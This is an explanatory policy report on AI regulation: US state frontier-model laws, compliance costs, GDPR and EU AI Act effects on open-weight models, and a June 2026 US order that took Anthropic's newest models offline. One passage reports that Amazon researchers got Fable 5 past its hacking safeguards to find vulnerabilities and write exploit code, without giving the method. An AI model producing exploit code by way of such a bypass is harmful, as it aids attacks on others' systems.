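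### The three laws that passed

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also relies on size. The table compares it with SB 1047 and with the laws in New York and Illinois.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, main duties 2028 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | developers of models costing over $100 million | frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | same as California | same as California |
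| Independent audit | yearly | none | none | yearly from 2028 |
| Ban on risky releases | yes | no | no | no |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of training compute cost | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

SB 53 became less strict as it moved through the legislature. The July 2025 version included audits from 2030 and applied to developers with $100 million in revenue. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing that September, lawmakers then dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Besides the published framework and release reports, the law mainly requires developers to report serious incidents and protects employees who raise concerns.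 Developers must describe how they handle catastrophic risk, but the law sets no standard for how well they must handle it.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

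Illinois went further than the other two states. From 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. It must also pay a share of the programme's running costs. From 2028, it must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest and publish the findings with sensitive details removed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if one is created.

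None of the three laws exempts open-weight models. In California and Illinois, "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights triggers the same report as launching a paid service. But the laws leave out the features of SB 1047 that most worried open developers. They impose no shutdown duty and do not require a developer to guarantee the safety of other people's versions. The duty to protect weights from theft covers only unreleased weights. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York's governor and legislature also agreed that when an outsider has modified a model, the original developer's incident report may explain the limits of what the developer knows.

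The laws mostly do not cover companies that adapt or host models. Under SB 53, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself. In New York, a company that only hosts a model or builds applications on it is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

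The three state laws could give foreign open-weight developers a small advantage. They apply to any frontier developer whose models are accessible in those states, which Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets as every major frontier developer in the world. But a state would struggle to collect a penalty from a Chinese company with no American assets, and American cloud providers could keep selling access to the company's model even if it ignored the law. The company would avoid only a few reports and, in Illinois, an audit, which is unlikely to change which model a customer picks.

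The revenue threshold also helps some open developers. An independent laboratory that gives its models away may train a very large one and still earn less than $500 million, in which case it has to file only the short release report and incident reports. Meta and Alibaba do not benefit, because the threshold counts the revenue of the whole corporate group.

### Estimates of compliance cost

Good estimates of what these laws cost a developer are hard to find. The Assembly committee called SB 1047's requirements "not onerous" without estimating their cost. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, used official estimates for other rules, including amendments to California's privacy law, and warned of costs in the billions of dollars. But those figures are totals for the whole economy, and the privacy law covers far more companies than the few that train frontier models.

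Rinehart works at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. A later AEI article estimated the hours needed to comply with the RAISE Act by having leading language models read the act and forecast them. The same method, applied to three other sets of AI rules, often produced estimates close to the official figures but predicted higher costs in later years. This is a weak check on the method because the models may have seen the official figures in training and lacked information about how a particular company already works.

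The Future Society estimated that the EU's draft rules would cost about €1.4 million for a model at the 10²⁶ threshold. Even a cost of $5 million a year under the state laws would be roughly 1% of revenue for the smallest company subject to all of their requirements, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Google.

### Progress under SB 53

No one can check the predictions about SB 1047, because it never took effect. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and AI has improved faster since then.

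METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) noted in January that the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for the best public models, compared with about seven hours if the old rate had continued.

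These figures are imprecise. In January the upper end of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model, was 2.3 times its central estimate, and METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. The tasks also mostly involve software. But a second measure supports the same conclusion. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which is the error they make when predicting unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, before any later training. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The data come from one company, but unlike launch dates, they describe the models themselves.

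SB 53 has not stopped rapid progress but may have slowed it slightly. If the law had made progress 5% slower, METR's doubling time would be about five days longer, a difference far too small to detect. The law also covers every major developer that serves Californians, so there is no unregulated group to compare them with.

The record also provides little evidence about the effects of a law like SB 1047, because SB 53 left out the provisions most likely to cause delay. Even SB 1047 might have seemed harmless for its first year or two, because its ban on risky releases would have affected developers only once they had a model dangerous enough to fall under it.

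### Whether a size threshold discourages growth

A light law could still slow some companies if it gave them a reason to stay small. The best evidence of this comes from French labour law. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studies the rules that apply once a firm reaches 50 employees, such as having to set up a works council. A successful invention usually makes a firm grow, so a firm with 49 employees has less to gain from one if growth brings extra costs.

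Aghion and colleagues found fewer innovative firms just below the 50-employee threshold than the trend among smaller firms would suggest. When demand rose in their export markets, firms generally patented more, but those just below 50 employees increased their patenting much less. The missing patents were mostly for minor improvements, since a firm with a major invention expects to grow well past 50 employees. They estimated that the rules acted like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduced total innovation in France by about 5%.

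The $500 million revenue threshold could have the same effect, but probably on very few companies and not for long. A developer that keeps 20% of its revenue as profit and would pay $5 million a year to comply would lose 5% of its profit by crossing the threshold, a bigger burden than in France. Another $25 million in revenue would make up for the loss, so the developer would have a reason to stay below the threshold only if it otherwise expected revenue between $500 million and $525 million. A company whose revenue doubles every year passes through that range in less than four weeks. Splitting the company in two would not keep it below the threshold, because the laws count affiliates together.

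The French result also suggests that frontier developers are the least likely to hold back, because a much better model is the kind of invention that takes a company far past the threshold. The compute threshold may matter more. Meta or Alibaba could avoid the state laws by training an open model with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations. At first the model would be almost as good as one trained above the threshold, but staying below it would leave the developer further behind each year as competitors trained larger models.

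## The European Union's data protection law and AI Act

Europe has a longer record of strict technology law than California, whose SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It lets people see, correct and erase the data that a company holds about them, and often requires the company to ask permission before using it. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue. Economists have since measured what happened to venture capital, mobile apps and the companies that supply software to websites.

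The GDPR is an imperfect guide to AI law. It applies to almost every business with European customers, and it restricts data that many of them need to make money. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to far fewer companies.

### Venture capital after the GDPR

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. If funding in the two places would otherwise have followed the same trend, any new gap between them measures the law's effect. The paper estimated that European technology start-ups closed about 18% fewer deals and raised about 40% less in the average deal.

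The American think tank ITIF (2018), which generally favours light technology regulation, reported that venture capital for EU technology firms had fallen by more than 50%. The arithmetic is right, since 82% as many deals at 60% of the average size gives 49% as much money. But the study measured a gap with the United States, which can open even when European investment is growing if American investment grows faster.

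Later estimates, which the Data Catalyst Institute publicised, showed 26.1% fewer deals a month and 33.8% less money per deal. The journal version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, also compared Europe with the rest of the world. The losses were largest among newer companies, companies that work with data and companies that sell to consumers. The GDPR burdens these companies most, which makes it more likely that the law caused the gap. The losses were much smaller after the EU enacted the law in 2016 than after the law took effect in 2018.

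Comparisons between regions can exaggerate a law's effect when money moves from one to the other. If investors respond to a law by moving €10 million from Berlin to Boston, European funding falls by €10 million but the gap grows by €20 million. Comparisons can also understate the effect, because American start-ups with European customers have to obey the GDPR too, and it may have hurt them as well. Data Catalyst supported Wagman's research and has argued that the GDPR harms growth, so confirmation from economists without that connection would be useful.

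*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), a newer working paper, follows established American investors over time. After the GDPR, these investors were less likely to fund a European start-up alone or to lead a group of investors, even allowing for how often they did either elsewhere. Lead investors in completed deals also tended to be closer to the start-up. The lead investor usually examines the company and negotiates the terms, so Europe may have lost expertise as well as money. Because the paper follows the same investors, its results can't be explained by new American funds with no interest in Europe entering the market. But Jin and Wagman worked on both studies, so the newer one is not independent confirmation.

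### Apps and web vendors

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store. Developers launched half as many new apps in the quarters after the law took effect. The law also made European apps less intrusive, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

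Consumers lose little when an app that hardly anyone uses disappears, but they may lose more when developers launch fewer apps. Developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so fewer launches mean fewer successful apps. Janßen and colleagues modeled how consumers choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them. Their model implies that in the long run the GDPR reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. This estimate does not include the value of the added privacy.

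Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study has no control group and probably overestimates how many apps left because of the GDPR. Other changes at the Play Store might explain the exits better. For instance, Google removes many low-quality apps, and outsiders cannot easily distinguish those from apps that developers withdrew. A good control group would be hard to find, because the GDPR also covers American apps that serve Europeans.

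Larger companies may benefit when a law makes customers cautious. In *Privacy & Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside vendors that supply more than 27,000 popular websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. In the week after the GDPR took effect, these websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. In an earlier version of the paper, Johnson and colleagues found that websites facing larger possible penalties dropped more vendors, which is good evidence that the law caused the change.

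Overall vendor use and concentration returned to their previous levels by the end of 2018. The effect lasted only among advertising vendors, the group that regulators examined most closely. Websites may have dropped vendors as a precaution and taken them back once they saw which kinds regulators were examining.

If businesses buying AI reacted as these websites did, they would drop small suppliers and keep Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which would hurt small open developers. But the GDPR also gives businesses a reason to choose open-weight models, because a business that runs one on its own computers does not have to send customers' data to any supplier. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's chatbot over the company's handling of personal data, but Italian businesses could still download DeepSeek's weights and run them on European servers.

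### The AI Act's duties for models

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. According to EUbusiness, the European Commission's guidelines define a general-purpose model as one that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. The threshold for the Act's stricter tier is 100 times higher.

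The stricter tier is for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add a smaller model to the tier. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of human control among these risks. The table shows which duties apply to each kind of model.

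| Duty | Ordinary model | Exempt open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | yes | no | yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | yes | no | yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | yes | yes | yes |
| Public summary of training content | yes | yes | yes |
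| Notice to the Commission, risk testing and mitigation, security, incident reports | no | no | yes |

A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building a systemic-risk model, which can be long before release. It does not need permission to continue training or to launch the model, so the stricter tier is much closer to disclosure and auditing than to licensing.

Most companies that adapt someone else's model are exempt from these duties. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a company usually becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This rule also exempts the thousands of people who publish modified models online. Many of them might otherwise stop, as app developers apparently did under the GDPR.

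### What the open-source exemption is worth

The European Commission (2025) guidelines set three conditions for the exemption. The licence must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must not monetise it. The developer must also publish the parameters and information about the model's architecture and use, but need not publish the training code or data. The AI Act's definition of open-source is therefore closer to that of an open-weight model with a permissive licence than to the Open Source Initiative's.

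Meta's Llama models do not meet the licence condition for the AI Act's open-source exemption, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta. The largest Llama 3.1 model would not have qualified under any licence, because its training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Meta, which is almost four times the threshold for systemic risk.

Some very capable open models have remained below that threshold. A common rule of thumb multiplies six operations by the number of parameters a model uses at a time and by the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

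6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a third of the threshold. Open developers are likely to outgrow the exemption as they train larger models, unless the Commission uses its power to raise the threshold.

The monetisation condition makes the exemption less useful for attracting investment. Under Recital 103 of the Act, a model does not qualify if its developer charges for it or monetises it in other ways, including through technical support. Uploading a model to a public repository does not count as monetisation. The condition is less clear for a developer that gives away the weights and also sells optional services. Investors want a developer to earn money from its models, but the more directly it does so, the more likely it is to lose the exemption. Universities, non-profits and companies that make their money elsewhere, such as chipmakers, qualify most easily.

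The exemption also saves little money. An exempt developer avoids some documentation and the cost of a European representative, but still has to write a copyright policy and summarise its training data. In Qiu and colleagues' formal model, a developer releases its technology openly only if the duties it would avoid are expensive enough. The duties avoided here are probably not expensive enough to persuade a company with valuable technology.

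The exemption shifts some of the developer's costs to businesses that use the model. They need to know its limits and how to integrate it, but an exempt developer only has to tell them what the exemption's publication rules require. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, apply whether the model is open or closed. A bank that chose an exempt model for credit scoring might save on licence fees but spend more on its own testing.

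### The Code of Practice

Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. A developer that does not sign the code has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

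Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The current list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter and, according to TechInformed, called the rest "overreach". Meta refused to sign, saying the code would hold back innovation. No Chinese developer is on the list.

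Mistral, IBM and Black Forest Labs signed the code, and all of them publish model weights. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed, and each has released open-weight models alongside its closed ones. The absence of Meta and the Chinese companies therefore does not show that the code is especially hard on open developers. Signing seems to depend more on a company's relations with European regulators than on whether it publishes its weights.

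### Enforcement and the digital omnibus

On August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for model developers. It can request information, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

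The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €50 million could be fined 30% of it, while Google could be fined up to 3%. Independent open developers are often small, so the maximum fine could worry their investors more than it worries Google's. The Commission can impose less, and has not yet had to decide how it would treat a small open developer.

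A developer can launch a model without the AI Office's approval, so The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) overstates the new powers when it describes them as a form of pre-release review. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the Commission's first choice, with formal powers to be used when discussions fail. Still, a regulator that can remove a model from the market has considerable influence over a company that wants to launch one.

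So far the AI Office has mainly asked questions. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in Europe and had found the Office very cooperative until then. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. That month, several civil society groups urged EU leaders to go further by evaluating models and, if necessary, imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations.

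The AI Office may not have enough staff to do much more. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that 36 people work in the unit that evaluates models. A small team makes burdensome investigations less likely, but it could also delay a developer that needs an answer before a launch.

The EU has postponed other parts of the AI Act. In June 2026 it adopted the digital omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to simplify the law, which took effect in late July. The omnibus delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices to August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) cites the lack of finished technical standards as one reason for the delay. The omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose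 models, as the National Law Review points out, and it gave the AI Office more authority over products that a developer builds on its own model.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo mainly criticizes the high-risk rules, which apply to companies that put AI to sensitive uses. If those rules are too strict, they would discourage Europeans from using any AI. They give customers little reason to switch from closed models to open ones, because both face the same rules.

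### Products that reached Europe late

Several AI products have reached Europe late, and some have never been fully released there. Companies usually blamed regulation, but the table shows that the laws involved were mostly about privacy and competition.

| Product | American release | European release | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | GDPR |
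| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | GDPR |
| Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | licence excludes EU developers | GDPR, according to reports |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | licence excludes EU developers | unclear |

Google postponed Bard in the EU after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information about data protection. Meta postponed its assistant there in June 2024, when the same regulator asked it to stop training models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Apple blamed its delay of Apple Intelligence on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest technology companies open their products to rivals. But Apple was fighting the law at the time, and blaming it could help Apple bargain. The update that brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones also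 added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so many Europeans might have had to wait for their language anyway.

The AI Act's duties for models did not apply to any of these products when the companies made their decisions. Meta may have been preparing for the Act, since European lawmakers had agreed on its main terms in December 2023, but that agreement cannot explain why Google held back Bard five months earlier.

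Two of the products also reached Britain before the EU, even though Britain had kept a privacy law almost identical to the GDPR after Brexit. Google launched Bard there in March 2023, and Meta did not exclude British developers from Llama 3.2. The difference probably came from how the companies expected regulators to apply the law rather than from its text.

Meta's licences are the most important case for open models. When Meta released Llama 3.2, it withheld the rights to the vision models, which can interpret images, from individuals living in the EU and companies based there, though they could still use the text-only models. Llama 4 had the same exclusion, which covered the entire release because all its models can handle images. Both licences still allowed people in the EU to use products that others had built on the models.

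Meta's decision contradicts the simple prediction that strict rules push users towards open models. Legal uncertainty may have removed an open model from the European market while the closed models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic remained available. A closed developer can adapt its service to Europe, for example by deleting a user's data or switching off a feature. An open developer publishes the same file for everyone, so if it cannot accept the legal risk in one region, it can do little except exclude that region in the licence. European developers could switch to Mistral or Qwen, which would move usage from one open model to another.

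Under the Commission's guidelines, when a developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there can become legally responsible for the model itself. A start-up that ignored the Llama licence could therefore face both a dispute with Meta and the duties of a model provider.

The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to share it. The Commission wanted to examine the model but could not yet use its enforcement powers, so the delay shows the weakness of a voluntary arrangement rather than the burden of a law.

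### Investment and licensing under the AI Act

There is no well-known equivalent of the GDPR studies for the AI Act. Comparing European AI investment before and after the Act would be weak evidence of the law's effect, because the AI boom began while lawmakers were still negotiating it. A few very large American deals also dominate the global totals. Europe's AI investment could therefore rise while its share of the world's total falls, without the Act causing either change.

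It may also be too early to measure the AI Act's effect on investment. European investment reacted much less when the EU enacted the GDPR than when companies had to start obeying it. For the AI Act's duties on models, the nearest equivalents to that later date are August 2025, when the duties began to apply, and August 2026, when fines became possible. The omnibus may eventually allow a better test, because it postponed the rules for some uses of AI but not for others. Economists could compare European start-ups that sell hiring or credit software with start-ups whose products face no high-risk rules, to see whether the first group gained funding after the postponement.

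Mistral, a European developer of open-weight models, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the Act's model duties began. Most of the money came from ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. The Act therefore did not deter every investor, but Mistral might have raised more without it. Some of Mistral's appeal also comes from European demand for models that no foreign government can switch off.

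There is also no well-known study of whether developers have opened their models to gain the exemption, but their actions suggest that few have. Meta kept the 700-million-user condition in its Llama 4 licence, although deleting it would have removed one obstacle to the exemption. DeepSeek released its R1 model under a fully permissive licence in January 2025, seven months before the duties began, while competing for users worldwide.

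OpenAI released GPT-OSS under a permissive licence three days after the duties took effect. That timing looks more like a response to the AI Act, but OpenAI had announced the plan in March, when DeepSeek's success had put pressure on American companies to publish weights. OpenAI also had to meet the Act's requirements for its closed models, so an exemption for GPT-OSS would have reduced its compliance burden very little.

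## The US order that took Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026

The European laws mostly delayed products before they went on sale, but in June 2026 the US government went further and interrupted a service people were already using. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. The episode is a rare example of how customers and investors react when a leading closed model becomes unavailable, although other events in the same few weeks may also have influenced them.

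### From a voluntary review to a shutdown

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide which models qualified. A developer could then give the government access to its model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". The public might wait longer, because sharing with those partners would be only a limited release.

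An earlier draft had proposed a 90-day review. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May because of concerns about American competitiveness, then shortened the review. The final order also stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for the general public, blocks many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 blocks fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

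Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Their report reached senior officials, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

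Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including several older and weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

On June 26 the government let a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and had promised the government early access to future models.

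OpenAI's newest models faced a different kind of restriction. On June 26 the company announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, but at the government's request offered it only to selected partners. There were around 20 partners, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had a choice. The company described its cooperation as part of its normal engagement with the government, and its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the limited preview a "short-term step". But TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* cites a report that the administration would approve customers case by case. OpenAI had also just seen the government shut down a product from Anthropic, a competitor, so the request would have been hard to refuse.

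### Why a nationality rule became a general outage

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. It sends such letters fairly often to chip companies, usually about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national.

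The order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as exporting it to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic therefore could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, which would have missed an Indian engineer on a work visa in Seattle and needlessly blocked an American on holiday in Paris. Checking passports would have wrongly excluded permanent residents of the United States, who do not count as foreign under these rules. Business accounts were harder, because Anthropic would have needed to know the immigration status of its customers' employees.

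Anthropic had no system for checking any of this, and the order took effect immediately. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But violations can carry criminal penalties, and a general shutdown was the only quick way to be sure of complying. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose, since an outage that affects Americans attracts more attention than one that affects only foreigners.

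The legal basis for the order was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had concluded in three opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which implies that Commerce does not already have that power. One of the two provisions Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order also applied to Canadians.

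The government's best argument is probably that distillation could give a foreign company some of the technology without access to the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing under the current rules. Programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that program as a deemed export.

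Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

The same legal tool would not have worked against an open-weight model. The export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and Reddie observes that open-weight models have so far not been subject to export restrictions because nobody can contain a model after publication. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, was one of the models that reproduced the exploit code in Anthropic's tests. If those tests are right, the order took the capability from Anthropic's paying customers while anyone could still download it from a competitor.

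### What slowed

Public access was delayed by a few weeks. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Anthropic switched it off, and it was unavailable for a little over 18 days. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its announcement. Ordinary preparation may account for some of that time, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the request had delayed the full release.

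Fable 5 was also slightly less useful when it came back. The new filter stops more harmless requests than before during routine programming and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Programmers who pay for the best model therefore sometimes get the second best, a loss that the number of days offline doesn't measure.

There is much less evidence about development inside the companies. The order did not stop Anthropic from training new models, and its American employees could keep using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in their research. Its foreign employees lost access to both models and regained Mythos 5 two weeks later, under the letter of June 26. According to Mayer Brown, that letter did not mention Fable 5.

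The order could have slowed research considerably if many of Anthropic's researchers were foreign nationals who relied on the newest models. Peter Alexander of the consultancy Z-Ben Advisors estimated that about 40% of AI engineers in the United States are of Chinese origin. That figure is a poor measure of how many people the order affected, because it includes American citizens and permanent residents, who were exempt, and omits foreigners from other countries.

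The dispute also took staff time. Anthropic sent senior technical people to Washington, built the new filter in about two weeks and promised computing power and staff for government testing. These costs are not public, but they are probably small for a company whose revenue, according to Quartz, was running at $47 billion a year.

Anthropic probably lost only a modest amount of revenue as well. At that rate it takes in about $2.3 billion every 18 days, but its older models, which had earned nearly all of its revenue before June 9, stayed on sale throughout. It mainly lost the extra money that Fable 5 would have brought in. Even a loss of $200 million would be less than 0.5% of a year's revenue.

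Later launches suggest that development continued quickly. In the first 11 days of September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, about three months after Fable 5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, about ten weeks after the GPT-5.6 preview. Both companies may have started this work before the order, so the dates are only weak evidence that the order didn't slow development.

Measures of capability don't help either, because the interruption lasted only 18 days. METR estimates that AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, which implies growth of about 12% in that time. If all research at Anthropic had stopped for those 18 days, its next model's time horizon would have been about 11% shorter than otherwise. The uncertainty in METR's estimate of a single model's time horizon is many times larger than that.

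### Zhipu's shares

The investor reaction that attracted the most attention was in Hong Kong, where Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology. Zhipu makes the open-weight GLM models. The market had already closed for the weekend when Commerce sent its letter. On Monday, June 15, Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 48% and closed 33% higher. According to The Next Web's *Zhipu shares jump* (2026), Wall Street banks were betting that China would be the clear winner from the American restrictions.

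Investors had other reasons to buy Zhipu's shares. Caixin's headline, *New Model Sends Zhipu AI's Stock Soaring* (2026), attributes the rise to GLM-5.2, Zhipu's most powerful model to date. The company launched it for subscribers at almost the same time and promised to publish it that week. JPMorgan raised its target price for the shares from HK$950 to HK$1,400, and Bank of America began covering the company with a buy recommendation.

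The analysts were optimistic partly because of the order, since they expected Chinese companies to gain as American models became harder to get. But they also expected American models to become more expensive, which has nothing to do with export controls. The banks' price targets cannot explain the whole rise, because the shares closed on Monday at HK$1,457, above both targets.

Most of Zhipu's gain seems to have come from factors specific to Zhipu. Shares of MiniMax, another Chinese developer that has published model weights, rose only 7.4%, and they should have risen about as much as Zhipu's if investors had simply expected American customers to move to Chinese open models. The comparison is rough and may understate the order's effect, because JPMorgan had become more pessimistic about MiniMax that day.

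The two companies' shares had also been falling before the order, as the table shows.

| Date in 2026 | Zhipu, HK$ | MiniMax, HK$ | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 29 | 1,993 (day's high) | 840 | months of enthusiasm for AI shares |
| June 12 | 1,097 | 396 | two-week slide |
| June 15 | 1,457 | about 425 | US order, GLM-5.2, new analyst ratings |
| July 7 | 1,610 | – | US controls lifted a week earlier |

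Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) linked the slide to the approach of early July, when the first large investors could start selling. A share that has lost 45% in two weeks can rebound sharply on any good news, and Monday's close was still 27% below the May peak.

Zhipu's share price was unusually volatile because so few of its shares were for sale. Lee, an editor at the business site Bamboo Works, counts about 11.74 million freely tradable shares, less than 3% of the company. They were worth about HK$17 billion at Monday's closing price. Trading in those shares raised Zhipu's market value by roughly HK$160 billion ($20 billion) in one day, a gain of about 190 times its 2025 revenue.

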